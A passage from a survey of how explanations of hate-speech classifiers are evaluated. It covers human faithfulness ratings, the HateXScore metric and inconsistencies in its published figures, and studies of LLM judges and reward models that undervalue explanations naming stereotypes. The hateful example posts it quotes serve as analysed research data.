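Muscato and colleagues included a small human study, which is one way to try to settle which of the many conflicting metrics is right. Five annotators saw 40 HateXplain posts with the classifier's label and its highlighted words, and rated plausibility, faithfulness and complexity from 1 to 5. For faithfulness, they were told to judge whether the prediction would probably change if the highlighted words were removed.

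The researchers describe the annotators' agreement as low but give no kappa or alpha. One post said that girls joining the Boy Scouts had better bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The highlights included "joining", "bring", "real" and "women", but not "sandwiches", the word that most clearly evokes the stereotype. For plausibility, two annotators gave a 4 and the others gave 3, 2 and 1. For faithfulness, three gave a 4 and the others gave 3 and 2.

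The annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the highlights made sense. But whether the prediction would change without the highlighted text depends on the classifier, and nobody had shown the annotators its prediction for the altered post. They had to guess, although a computer could have run the test in a moment.

More raters or better agreement wouldn't solve this. As with similarity scores, two classifiers can produce the same explanation but reach their verdicts for different reasons. Removing the highlighted words might change one classifier's verdict but not the other's, because the other relied on "sandwiches". Raters see the same screen in both cases, so they have no basis for rating the two differently. A valid measure of faithfulness has to give the two different scores, so it will disagree with the raters about at least one of them.

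Ratings from people who see only the post, the label and the explanation therefore can't validate a faithfulness metric, even if the raters are asked how "faithful" the explanation is. A metric might still correlate with their ratings, because classifiers often rely on words that people find relevant, but this would show that the classifier's reasons tend to be plausible. A poor correlation wouldn't count against the metric either, since the classifier could be relying on words that people find irrelevant, and the metric could be identifying them correctly.

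Sun, Wang and colleagues left human ratings out of their study for this reason. They describe a better check from earlier research, in which researchers edited models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations and tested whether a metric ranked the faithful one higher. For hate speech, one could train a classifier to flag every post that contains a harmless word such as "Tuesday". The correct explanation for those flags would then be known, and a good metric should rank explanations that cite "Tuesday" higher, even if they look implausible. A metric that passes this test could still fail on an ordinary classifier, whose reasons are more complex.

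Human judgments can also be used in these tests if researchers compare them with something the model did. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues showed annotators 48 comments with different kinds of highlighting and asked how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. They compared the ratings with the change they had measured when they swapped the groups. When annotators used the highlighting they found easiest to interpret (3.18 out of 5), their ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the measured bias. The correlation was 0.40 for attention, which they found hardest to interpret (2.26).

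## HateXScore, a combined score for hate speech explanations

A deletion test checks only the words an explanation quotes, so an explanation can pass even if its stated reason is nonsense. Hu and Lee designed HateXScore, presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, to check several parts of an explanation at once. It needs no human-written reference. It also doesn't use the dataset's label, so an explanation can get the maximum score even if the annotators disagreed with its verdict.

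### The four parts

The score is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

1. Stated conclusion is 1 if the explanation explicitly calls the post hateful or non-hateful, and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Quotation faithfulness measures what happens to the model's prediction when a program masks the words the explanation quotes. For a hateful verdict, it is high if the probability of "hateful" falls a lot. For a non-hateful verdict the scale is reversed, so it is high if masking the words changes little.
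3. Target-group identification is 1 if the explanation names a protected group, and 0 if it doesn't. The groups come from lists based on the policies of the United Nations, Meta, YouTube or Twitter, and users can choose which list to apply.
4. Consistency is 1 if the verdict, the quotation and the group fit together, and 0 if they don't.

Consistency depends on a threshold of 0.3 for quotation faithfulness. With Q for quotation faithfulness and T for target-group identification, the printed rule is

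consistency = 1 if the verdict is hateful, Q > 0.3 and T = 1

consistency = 1 if the verdict is non-hateful, Q ≤ 0.3 and T = 0

consistency = 0 in all other cases

HateXScore = (stated conclusion + Q + T + consistency) / 4

In the invented probabilities for the deportation tweet, removing "illegal", "immigrants", "americans" and "depo" together lowered the probability of "hateful" by 0.51. An explanation that quotes those four words, names immigrants and concludes that the tweet is hateful scores (1 + 0.51 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.88. If it quotes only "illegal", whose removal lowers the probability by 0.03, it fails the consistency check and scores (1 + 0.03 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.51.

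Because of the threshold, increasing the same explanation's quotation faithfulness from 0.30 to 0.31 would raise its score from 0.575 to 0.83.

The four parts have equal weight in the formula, but they aren't independent. An explanation of a hateful verdict that doesn't name a group loses half of the possible score, a quarter for target-group identification and a quarter for consistency. The quarter for stating a conclusion is much easier to get, since models are prompted to give one, and nearly every English explanation in the experiments gets it.

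### One explanation and two altered versions

Hu and Lee illustrate the score with a post that reads "Calling white trash is an insult to styrofoam! The Klan is despicable." A model classified it as hateful. Its explanation quotes "white trash", describes the phrase as a slur against White people, and adds that calling the Klan despicable is criticism of an extremist organisation.

They then wrote two altered versions of the explanation. In one, they replaced the quoted phrase "white trash" with "white bubble", which isn't in the post. In the other, they kept "white trash" and its description as a slur, but removed the mention of whom it targets.

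| | Original | "White bubble" | No group named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated conclusion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quotation faithfulness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Target-group identification | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HateXScore | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the "white bubble" version, the post contains nothing to mask, so quotation faithfulness is 0 and consistency also fails. In the last version, the quotation still affects the prediction, but the explanation names no group, so it again fails two checks.

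A simple word search would not produce the zero for the missing group, because "White" is on the English group list and appears in the quoted slur. Such a search would give the explanation a 1, so the scoring must either disregard quoted words or rely on a person's judgment.

The dataset labels this post non-hateful, which seems the better reading because the writer is apparently insulting the Klan. The original explanation still gets a perfect score, because HateXScore checks only whether an explanation quotes words that matter to the model, names a group and gives the verdict that these suggest.

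### Results on six datasets

Hu and Lee tested GPT-4o and six smaller open models: Llama 8B, Qwen 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma at three sizes. These models are old by late 2026, so the results are more useful for judging the metric than for choosing a model. The posts came from HateXplain, Latent Hatred, HASOC (tweets), ToxiCN (Chinese), KOLD (Korean) and HateCheck, which consists of short test posts written from templates to expose specific weaknesses in classifiers.

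Models with similar accuracy often had very different explanation scores:

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Quotation | Group | Consistency | HateXScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, Mistral 7B | 0.853 | 0.156 | 0.807 | 0.240 | 0.551 |
| HateCheck, Gemma 27B | 0.851 | 0.334 | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.727 |
| HateCheck, Gemma 9B | 0.838 | 0.554 | 0.894 | 0.685 | 0.783 |
| HASOC, Gemma 27B | 0.646 | 0.295 | 0.551 | 0.711 | 0.639 |
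| HASOC, GPT-4o | 0.562 | 0.850 | 0.527 | 0.949 | 0.832 |
| KOLD, GPT-4o | 0.741 | 0.792 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.942 |

On HateCheck, Mistral is as accurate as Gemma 27B and usually names a group, but the words it quotes rarely affect its prediction, which accuracy alone would not show. Almost half of Mistral's HateXScore of 0.551 comes from stating a conclusion, and its other components average 0.40.

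It isn't clear how much of the gap reflects bad explanations. The prompt calls for an explanation followed by a conclusion, but not for quotations. It also includes a warning against "over-reliance on keywords", although quotation faithfulness is highest when a verdict depends on a few words. A model that describes a post's overall message, as the prompt seems to encourage, could therefore score badly. A model with more extreme probabilities can also show a larger drop when words are removed, so part of the difference between models may reflect their confidence.

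Hu and Lee repeated the tests with two worked examples in the prompt and found the overall pattern unchanged, which holds for GPT-4o and Qwen but not for Llama. Llama's score dropped from 0.827 to 0.477 on HateXplain, taking it from second place to last, and from 0.850 to 0.539 on HateCheck. A low HateXScore can therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

Most tweets in HASOC's "hateful" class attack no group that an explanation could name, because the class also includes swearing and personal insults. Mandl, Modha and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020*, report that of the 418 tweets in this class in the English test set, 287 were merely profane, 87 insulted or threatened an individual, and only 33 were hate speech (the three counts fall slightly short of the total). This undermines the reading of Hu and Lee, who treat HASOC as a dataset of implicit hate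 and take GPT-4o's low score for naming groups as a sign that oblique attacks on identity are difficult. GPT-4o's prompt also defined hate speech as an attack on a group, which probably explains much of its poor accuracy on HASOC.

### Agreement with human judges

Three experts judged 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. They scored each one 0 or 1 on quotation faithfulness and on target-group identification, and gave their own verdict on the post. The annotators worked in person and received the local average wage, according to the *Responsible NLP Checklist* submitted with the paper (Hu and Lee, 2026).

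To compare the metric with the experts, Hu and Lee turned its quotation scores into 0 or 1 at the 0.3 threshold and treated the metric as a fourth rater. The table shows Fleiss' kappa.

| | Three experts | Three experts and the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation faithfulness | 0.758 | 0.783 |
| Target-group identification | 0.731 | 0.746 |

The second column measures agreement among all four raters, meaning the three experts and the metric. Only three of the six pairs of raters include the metric. The other three pair one expert with another, so the experts' agreement with each other can keep the figure high even if the metric agrees poorly with them. If chance agreement is the same for both kinds of pair, the pooled kappa is roughly the average of the kappa between experts and the kappa between the metric and the experts. A metric with a kappa of only 0.50 against the experts would then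 still give a pooled kappa of about 0.63 for quotation faithfulness.

The same reasoning can be used to estimate the metric's kappa with the experts from the pooled figures. A rise in the pooled figure from 0.758 to 0.783 implies a kappa of about 2 × 0.783 − 0.758 = 0.81. For groups, it would be about 0.76. These rough estimates suggest that the metric agreed with the experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. Publishing the pairwise figures would have made a stronger case than the pooled ones do.

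For groups, this is decent evidence that the program can do what a person would do. It is harder to interpret for quotation faithfulness, because people who see only a post and an explanation can judge whether the quotation is accurate and relevant, but not whether masking the quoted words would change the prediction. GPT-4o's quotations may usually have been accurate and relevant and also influenced the prediction, so the experts and the metric would agree while measuring different things. The test also covers only one model, and the 0-or-1 conversion treats a fall of 0.31 the same as a fall of 0.99.

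Hu and Lee also looked at posts where the model's classification differed from the dataset's label. Annotators agreed with the model in 74.8% of cases where its explanation scored above 0.5, and with the label in 77.3% of cases where the explanation scored 0.5 or less. Hu and Lee suggest using the score to find questionable labels, such as the non-hateful label that Latent Hatred gives the post "hate white people". Gemma 9B classified that post as hateful, and its explanation scored 1.0.

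The difference is large, but there are two other possible reasons for it. One is that the annotators saw the model's reasoning on the form where they gave their verdict, and a good explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues, including Lee, showed this in an experiment with GPT-3.

The other possible reason is that explanations of hateful verdicts can score higher. Under the rule as printed, they can reach 1.0, while explanations of non-hateful verdicts mostly score near or below 0.5. High-scoring conflicts would then mostly be posts that the model called hateful and the dataset didn't, and low-scoring conflicts would mostly be the reverse. Annotators who leaned towards "hateful" in doubtful cases would side with the model in the first group and with the label in the second. Separate figures for the two kinds of conflict would show whether this is the reason,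 but the published table gives neither those figures nor the number of posts in each group.

### Harmless posts and the consistency rule

Suppose someone posts "the new family next door brought us soup". A model classifies the post as non-hateful and quotes "brought us soup" as evidence that the remark is friendly. Masking those words barely changes the prediction, so quotation faithfulness is close to 1. The consistency rule for non-hateful verdicts requires 0.3 or less, so the explanation fails that rule. It also names no protected group, because the post doesn't attack one. Although nothing is wrong with the explanation, its score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

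No explanation of a non-hateful verdict can do better than 0.75 under this rule:

| Non-hateful verdict | Stated conclusion | Quotation | Group | Consistency | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted words don't matter, no group named | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Quoted words matter, no group named | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.575 |
| Quoted words don't matter, group named | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

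The highest score goes to an explanation that names a group, which the consistency rule counts as a fault.

However, the software may not have implemented the printed rule. Some of the reported averages are impossible under that rule, assuming every column averages the same posts. The arithmetic behind this isn't in the paper.

GPT-4o's explanations on HASOC average 0.527 for naming a group and 0.949 for consistency, so at least 42.2% of them (0.949 − 0.527) are consistent without naming a group. The rule allows that only for non-hateful verdicts with a quotation faithfulness of 0.3 or less. Even if every other explanation scored 1, the average faithfulness would be at most about 0.70 (0.422 × 0.3 + 0.578 × 1), but the reported average is 0.850.

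The discrepancy is larger in the Korean results. GPT-4o named a group in 99.7% of its explanations on KOLD, and 98.0% were consistent. An explanation that names a group can be consistent only if the verdict is hateful, so GPT-4o must have called at least 97.7% of the posts hateful. Half of the 4,000 posts are labeled non-hateful, which would limit its accuracy to 52.3%, but its reported accuracy is 74.1%.

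A plausible partial explanation is that the software counts a non-hateful verdict as consistent when quotation faithfulness is above the threshold, whether or not the explanation names a group. That rule would be more sensible, and it would make both sets of averages possible. It would also explain why Hu and Lee found that raising the threshold lowered the scores, since under the printed rule a higher threshold makes it easier for non-hateful verdicts to pass. It doesn't explain Llama's result on ToxiCN with two worked examples. If 47% of those explanations had a quotation faithfulness above 0.3, the average would be at least 0.14, but the reported figure is 0.098.

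The worked examples don't show which rule applied, because the table of examples and the discussion give different scores. For the post "Cut immigration by at least 75%! Raise does not do enough!", which the model called non-hateful, the table gives the explanation 0 for the quotation and 1 for the group, while the discussion reverses the two. The combined score is 0.5 in both versions. Another explanation scores 1.0 in the table and 0.80 in the discussion.

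Hu and Lee mention group lists embedded in their code, but the paper's ACL Anthology page doesn't link to any code. Until they release it, researchers who implement the printed formulas may get scores that aren't comparable with the published ones. The part scores are safer to use than the total, especially on datasets with many harmless posts.

### Naming the group without the stereotype

Target-group identification is the part of HateXScore closest to stereotype awareness. For the deportation tweet, an explanation earns the point if it mentions immigrants. BART's "Immigrants are taking over society" would also earn it, even though it gives the wrong stereotype. A longer explanation with the same mistake would lose nothing on the other three parts if it quoted the influential words and concluded that the tweet was hateful.

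The two altered versions of the "white trash" explanation don't test for this, because each removes something that HateXScore explicitly checks for. A better test would keep the quotation, the group and the conclusion, but say that "white trash" accuses White people of controlling the banks. This explanation would still score 1.0, even though it is nonsense.

*HateMirage* (Kasu, Biradar and colleagues, 2026) explains 4,530 comments based on debunked claims, with separate fields for the target, the intent and the possible social effect. For a comment that blames a religious group and a political party for spreading COVID, the target field lists the groups and the intent field describes the accusation that they made the pandemic worse on purpose. Comparing an explanation with a list of groups could check only the target field.

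Even checking whether an explanation identifies the targeted group is difficult. Hu and Lee acknowledge that if a post attacks several groups, an explanation gets full credit for naming one. The English list based on UN guidance also includes some slurs, such as "retarded", so an explanation might get credit for repeating the post's abuse without saying whom it targets.

The same list has no entry for women or transgender people, although the United Nations' *Targets of hate* page and the Korean version of the list cover both. According to *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), 730 of HateCheck's 2,563 hateful posts target those two groups. Posts about them, including harmless ones, make up 26% of the dataset. If explanations of those posts got no credit, the average for naming a group couldn't exceed 0.74, but GPT-4o reached 0.889. The experiments therefore probably used a fuller list,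 such as the one for Meta, or a looser way of matching words. Using the printed UN list unchanged would lower the scores of correct explanations of misogynistic and transphobic posts.

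## Language models and reward models as judges

HateXScore doesn't check whether an explanation names the right stereotype, but a language model can compare the explanation with the post. Researchers either prompt a large language model such as GPT-5 to rate or compare explanations (an LLM judge), or use a reward model, which is trained on preference data to give a text a numerical quality score.

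In the few studies that allow a comparison, LLM judges and people rank whole systems similarly. There is much less evidence that LLM judges assess individual explanations well. Two widely used reward models tend to give explanations lower scores for naming a stereotype.

### What a judge is asked

An LLM judge receives the post, the explanation and instructions for scoring. Vecchi and colleagues ask for a whole number from 1 to 5 and describe what each score means. A score of 1 means the explanation is misleading or fabricated, and a 5 means it is precise and complete. The judge receives no reference and must answer with only the number.

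The judge in *ExPO-HM* compares an explanation of a hateful meme with a human-written reference and rates the match from 0 to 10. A score of 5 or 6 means that the explanation captures some of the key points, and 7 or 8 means that it captures most of them.

A judge with a reference can recognise paraphrases that word-counting scores miss. But the reference for the deportation tweet leaves out the attack on Democrats, so it gives the judge no basis for rewarding an explanation that covers it. A judge without a reference could reward that explanation if it correctly interpreted "dems" and "depo".

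Researchers can also show the judge two explanations and ask which is better. The judge then doesn't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, but its choice doesn't show whether either explanation is good. Some judges favour whichever explanation comes first (or second), so it makes sense to ask again with the order swapped.

Vecchi and colleagues use "faithful" in their instructions to mean supported by the post. Their judge, like a human rater, can't see how a classifier reached its decision.

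### How a reward model learns

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of texts in which someone has marked the better one. The model gives each text a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If texts A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred to B is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A is one point ahead and 0.95 if A is three points ahead. Training adjusts the model to minimize −log P across all pairs, where P is the probability the model gave to the text that was preferred. This loss is larger when the model orders a pair wrongly, at 1.31 if the preferred text is one point behind compared with 0.31 if it is one point ahead.

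This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A reward of 0.08 therefore can't be interpreted by itself, and a 50% increase in reward may look large only because the starting score was close to an arbitrary zero.

A reward model's scores depend on its training pairs. Developers use general-purpose reward models to help train chatbots, and they often want those chatbots to avoid offensive language. But an explanation of a racist joke has to describe the racism, and a reward model may give the explanation a lower score for that.

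### An early test with GPT-3.5

In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) tested whether a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 rated explanations the way people do. They used 300 human-written explanations: 100 from Latent Hatred, 100 about the logical relation between two sentences, and 100 about fact-checked political claims. People and GPT-3.5 rated the informativeness and clarity of each explanation on a scale from 1 to 7.

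Crowd workers agreed too little for their ratings to be usable, with an alpha of only 0.139. The researchers then trained and tested graduate students and hired seven, who reached 0.721 overall and 0.68 on Latent Hatred. The students took 30 hours and cost $450, while GPT-3.5 took two hours and cost $2. GPT-3.5 rated every explanation three times, and its ratings agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.743, which shows that it was consistent but not that its ratings were correct.

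GPT-3.5's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.50 to 0.85 with the students' scores, depending on the dataset and the quality rated. The correlation was weaker for implicit hate than for the other two subjects. Huang and colleagues point out that most human scores for hate explanations fell between 4 and 7, which left little variation to detect.

They conclude that GPT-3.5 is better at coarse judgments than at fine ones. The table compares GPT-3.5's F1 on Latent Hatred with that of a program that always gives the most common answer.

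| Scale | Informativeness: GPT-3.5 | Informativeness: most common answer | Clarity: GPT-3.5 | Clarity: most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Low, moderate or high | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

F1 falls as the scale gets finer, but GPT-3.5's F1 of 0.97 on the two-way scale is little evidence that it can tell good explanations from bad ones, because nearly all of them count as "high". Its F1 advantage over the constant answer is largest on the seven-point scale. Even there, its typical error was slightly larger (0.86 points compared with 0.80 for informativeness), so it apparently gave the exact score more often but missed by more when it was wrong.

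Choosing between two explanations was not much easier. For implicit hate, GPT-3.5's F1 for picking the more informative one was below 0.40 even when the students' ratings of the two differed by three points.

### Explanations with and without the stereotype

Vecchi and colleagues tested whether judges and reward models value an explanation that names the stereotype. They took 30,899 posts from SBIC and had four language models with 10 to 27 billion parameters explain each post three times, with different amounts of help:

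- Level 1: the model sees only the post.
- Level 2: it also learns whether SBIC's annotators found the post offensive.
- Level 3: it also learns which group and which stereotype the annotators named.

The result is SBIC-Explain, a dataset of 370,788 explanations. For harmless posts, the annotators had written no stereotype, so levels 2 and 3 are nearly the same.

One post is a joke about someone who paints a computer black, hoping it will run faster, and finds that it no longer works. At level 1, the model Gemma 3 called the post a harmless misunderstanding of how computers work. At level 2, where it was told that the post was considered offensive and had to explain why, it suggested that the joke might belittle people with technical knowledge. At level 3, it explained that the joke relies on the stereotypes that Black people run fast and don't work. ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model,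 scored the three explanations 0.103, 0.080 and 0.005, giving the lowest score to the only one that explained the joke correctly.

To check whether people prefer the extra context, the researchers asked crowd workers to rank the three explanations for each of 200 posts, with 1 as the best rank. They collected 600 rankings and kept 343 after removing careless ones. People preferred level 3 on average, with a mean rank of 1.82, compared with 1.99 for level 2 and 2.18 for level 1.

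The next table shows how often people and models preferred the explanation with more context. URM is another general-purpose reward model, and HARM (Hate-Aware Reward Model) is the one Vecchi and colleagues built. The last column covers only offensive posts.

| | Level 2 over level 1 | Level 3 over level 1 | Level 3 over level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 56% | 61% | 59% |
| ArmoRM | 62% | 49% | 28% |
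| URM | 58% | 44% | 23% |
| LLM judges (average of four) | 19% | 18% | 11% |
| HARM | 73% | 87% | 79% |

ArmoRM and URM scored level 3 explanations above level 2 explanations in only about a quarter of cases. Chance would give half, so something about the level 3 explanations lowered their scores. Vecchi and colleagues think it is the offensive content. ArmoRM's rewards for level 3 explanations had a correlation of 0.45 with a separate classifier's inoffensiveness scores, which fits this view but doesn't prove it, because the levels also differ in other ways, such as how hard they are to read.

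### Removing the stereotype by hand

In a more direct test, the researchers removed the references to stereotypes from some level 3 explanations, and ArmoRM's rewards rose by 37% on average. One explanation said a joke implied that Ethiopians are "thin starving". The sanitised version mentioned only stereotypes about nationality and physical appearance, and its reward rose from 0.078 to 0.122. A moderator could no longer learn from it which nationality the joke targets or what the joke implies.

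The 37% is not very informative. Vecchi and colleagues don't give the number of explanations behind it, and the rewards for the four they print rose by 24%, 33%, 56% and 1,762%. The last figure is so large because the original reward, for an explanation of the computer joke, was almost zero. In absolute terms, that reward rose by about 0.03 and the other three by 0.02 to 0.04. All four rewards rose, which is reasonable evidence of a penalty, although the sanitised versions are also shorter.

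The sanitised version is sometimes more accurate. In one post, a Hmong American describes a post office clerk who pushes Chinese New Year stamps on them and thanks them in Chinese. The level 3 explanation treats the post as spreading the stereotype that Asian people don't assimilate, but the writer is complaining about being stereotyped. The model probably based this explanation on the annotated stereotype without regard to whether the post endorsed it. The sanitised version calls the post a personal encounter that may involve cultural assumptions, which is vague but closer to the truth, so it arguably deserved its higher reward.

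### How the judges' ties were counted

The LLM judges score much lower than the reward models in the table, but their 11% is not comparable with ArmoRM's 28% because ties did not count as correct, as Vecchi and colleagues explain in an appendix. A judge that can only answer with a whole number from 1 to 5 will often give two explanations the same score, while reward models produce decimals that rarely tie.

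The judges therefore scored level 3 strictly higher in 11% of pairs, and the other 89% are an unknown mixture of ties and preferences for level 2. If 80% of all pairs were ties, the judges would have preferred level 2 in 9%, and there would be no penalty for naming stereotypes. If there were no ties, they would have preferred level 2 in 89%, which would be a severe penalty. Counting each tie as half a point would have removed this ambiguity, because level 3 would then score 50% if the judges had no preference.

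Other results suggest that ties were common. The judges also scored level 2 above level 1 in only 19% of pairs, although level 2 usually doesn't name the stereotype. Their scores for level 3 explanations correlated only weakly with inoffensiveness (0.13, compared with 0.45 for ArmoRM). The study is good evidence that two reward models undervalue explanations with stereotypes, but it doesn't show that LLM judges do.

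The result is also limited because the judges were the same four models that wrote the explanations, and they had to score without reasoning first. A stronger model that reasons before answering might do better.

### HARM's two experts

ArmoRM scores a text on 19 attributes, such as coherence, truthfulness and safety, and then combines them into one reward. HARM keeps the 19 scores but learns a new way to combine them. It has two small components called experts, one for explanations of offensive posts and one for explanations of harmless posts:

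1. Each expert multiplies every attribute score by a number between 0 and 1, which reduces the influence of some attributes.
2. It then combines the results into a single score, using weights it has learned.
3. A mixing step decides how much each expert counts for this explanation.

With s₁ and s₂ for the experts' scores, p₁ and p₂ for their shares (which add up to 1), and β for a learned constant that sets the scale, the final reward is

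reward = β × (p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂)

Vecchi and colleagues trained HARM with the Bradley-Terry formula, using training pairs whose preferences they assumed rather than collected from people. They assumed that level 3 beats level 2 and level 2 beats level 1 for offensive posts, and that levels 2 and 3 both beat level 1 for harmless posts. They also used SBIC's offensiveness labels to train the mixing step to rely on the matching expert.

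The best version was trained only on pairs of level 1 and level 3 explanations, yet it also scored level 3 above level 2 in 79% of test pairs. It gave Gemma's level 1, 2 and 3 explanations of the computer joke scores of 16.8, 14.6 and 25.7. The level 3 explanation, the only one to get the joke right, scored highest. The level 2 explanation scored below level 1, contrary to the assumed order, but this seems fair because it was so far-fetched.

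The two experts contribute less than the new weights do. In cross-validation on the training data, a plain weighted sum of the 19 attributes ranked level 3 above level 2 in 73% of pairs, compared with 81% for the two-expert version. ArmoRM's attribute scores evidently contained most of the information needed to distinguish the levels, but its usual way of combining them disadvantaged level 3.

However, that information may have little to do with stereotypes. HARM gives a lot of weight to coherence and complexity, and level 3 explanations use more complex language than the others, so HARM could have partly learned to recognise their style. One could check this by replacing the stereotype in a level 3 explanation with a wrong one, keeping the prose equally polished, and seeing whether the reward drops, but the paper contains no such test.

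### Agreement with an assumed order

HARM ranked 79% of pairs in the order its designers had assumed, but people often didn't follow that order. The crowd workers preferred level 3 to level 2 for 59% of offensive posts and 52% of harmless ones, and they put all three levels in the assumed order in only 23% of cases, compared with 17% for random rankings. Their instructions should have favoured level 3, because they defined a faithful explanation as one that points out the offensive content, such as a stereotype.

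A program that always chose level 3 would score 100% on this test and agree with people on 59% of the offensive posts. If HARM's exceptions to the order are unrelated to people's exceptions, its agreement with people would be

0.79 × 0.59 + 0.21 × 0.41 = 0.55

The same calculation gives 0.46 for ArmoRM, so an advantage of 51 percentage points could shrink to nine. The true figures may be better or worse. Vecchi and colleagues don't report a direct comparison with the human rankings, although they could have made one. They describe the order as a diagnostic probe rather than error-free truth, and warn that HARM may have learned the habits of SBIC's annotators.

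On Civil Comments, a set of online comments with toxicity labels but no stereotypes, HARM scored level 2 above level 1 in 66% of pairs, compared with 53% for ArmoRM. It is unclear whether the higher rate is an improvement, since the crowd workers had preferred level 2 for only 48% of the offensive SBIC posts.

### Favourable evidence from hateful memes

The results for hateful memes are more encouraging. *ExPO-HM* trains a model to explain a meme before classifying it, and compares it with a baseline trained by a standard reinforcement learning method. GPT-4o mini, judging with a human reference, gave the baseline's explanations an average of 5.2 out of 10 and the new model's 6.2. Human raters' scores for helpfulness also rose, from 1.6 to 2.2 out of 4, where a 2 means the explanation needs major edits.

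People rated only these two systems, so a judge that guessed would have ranked them correctly half the time. Every meme in this test was also hateful, and the judge saw the model's prediction next to its explanation. Because the new model classifies memes more accurately than the baseline, some of its higher score could come from better predictions rather than better explanations.

Four other judges, including GPT-5, also preferred the new model but disagreed about how good it was. GPT-5 gave its explanations an average of 5.0, while a small Gemma model gave the same explanations 7.0. Under the prompt's definitions, a 5 means an explanation covers some of the key points and a 7 means it covers most of them. Small gaps between systems also depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o mini scored the baseline slightly above a model trained on labels alone with the original prompt (5.2 to 5.0),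 but slightly below it with a reworded one (5.1 to 5.2). Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same judge and prompt, and differences of a few tenths mean little.

The paper also proposes a score that needs no judge, called conditional decision entropy. It measures how unsure a model still is about its verdict after it has written the explanation:

entropy = −Σ p(verdict) × log p(verdict)

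If the model gives its verdict a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.06. At 0.5 it is 0.69, the maximum for two options. Across 60 training runs, entropy had a correlation of −0.78 with GPT-4o mini's ratings, so the models that were more certain tended to write explanations that the judge rated higher. But the baseline was slightly more certain when its verdict was wrong, with an average entropy of 0.23, than when it was right, with an average of 0.28.

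Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, offer a fuller comparison with human ratings. Three graduate students, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 rated explanations of memes by three versions of one model: the original, a version trained on background knowledge about memes, and a final version trained to detect hatefulness as well. These are the average scores for soundness on a scale from 1 to 5:

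| Rater | Original | With background knowledge | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.14 | 3.51 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5 | 1.98 | 3.33 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.83 | 4.05 | 4.23 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini both ranked the three versions as people did on all four qualities (soundness, informativeness, readability and persuasiveness). GPT-5's scores were also close to the human scores, differing by an average of 0.16 points across the 12 averages, compared with 0.33 for GPT-4o mini. Newer judges may do better.

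However, these are averages over many memes, and Xu and colleagues don't report whether GPT-5 and the students agreed about individual explanations. BERTScore could rank whole systems well while ranking single explanations poorly, as described in the section on similarity scores. A platform that wants to filter out bad explanations before moderators see them needs to know about agreement on individual explanations, though a researcher choosing between two models doesn't.

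### Judges that agree with each other but not with experts

The most detailed evidence on single items comes from counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge a hateful post. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared 12 open-weight models with experts who had scored 1,400 human-written replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness, and whether a reply could be used without editing, which the study calls suitableness.

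The models' highest kappa with the experts was 0.19 when they rated one reply at a time and 0.25 when they chose the better of two replies to the same post. The best result, 0.35, came from comparing Qwen 2.5 72B's separate coherence ratings to see which reply it had scored higher. This method was not better in general, partly because many models gave every reply the same score, including four of the 12 that did so in nearly every test. Adding examples or a list of criteria to the prompt didn't consistently help.

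The experts gave 95% of the replies a 1 or a 2 out of 5 for coherence, which made high agreement difficult. Rank correlations reached 0.43, so reporting only those would have made the judges look considerably better.

The models agreed with each other much more than with the experts. When they compared pairs of replies to the same post for coherence, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reached a kappa of 0.76, while OLMo's kappa with the experts was 0.21. For suitableness, OLMo and Qwen 2.5 72B reached 0.75, but no model's agreement with the experts on these pairs was distinguishable from chance. The five judges in *ExPO-HM* may likewise share preferences that people don't have, so their unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

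These findings may not carry over to explanations, because a judge of counterspeech decides whether a reply would work rather than whether a claim about a post is right. The 12 models are also well behind the best available in late 2026, and Alali and colleagues left out closed models because results with them are hard to reproduce. GPT-5's close match with people on memes suggests that stronger judges can do better, at least on averages.

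Alali and colleagues suggest having several models judge each item and sending the items they disagree about to a person. People would then read less hateful material, but this method would miss any mistake that all the models make, and the results for suitableness suggest that such mistakes can be common.

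## Judging whether the stereotype and its cultural background are right

A rater, whether a person or a language model, can tell that an explanation names the wrong stereotype only by knowing the right one. That can require knowing a forum's slang, the facts of a murder case or who wrote the post. Raters who lack this knowledge may not notice that they lack it, as with the Italian comment about Elena Cecchettin.

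### Three ways to get a stereotype wrong

In *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), annotators mark a stereotype only if a post concerns an identifiable group, gives that group an attribute, and generalises the attribute beyond one individual. For example, "My neighbour is lazy" fails the last condition.

An explanation can miss a stereotype that meets these conditions, invent one that isn't in the post, or repeat the stereotype as fact. Here is what each error could look like for the deportation tweet:

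| Error | Explanation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
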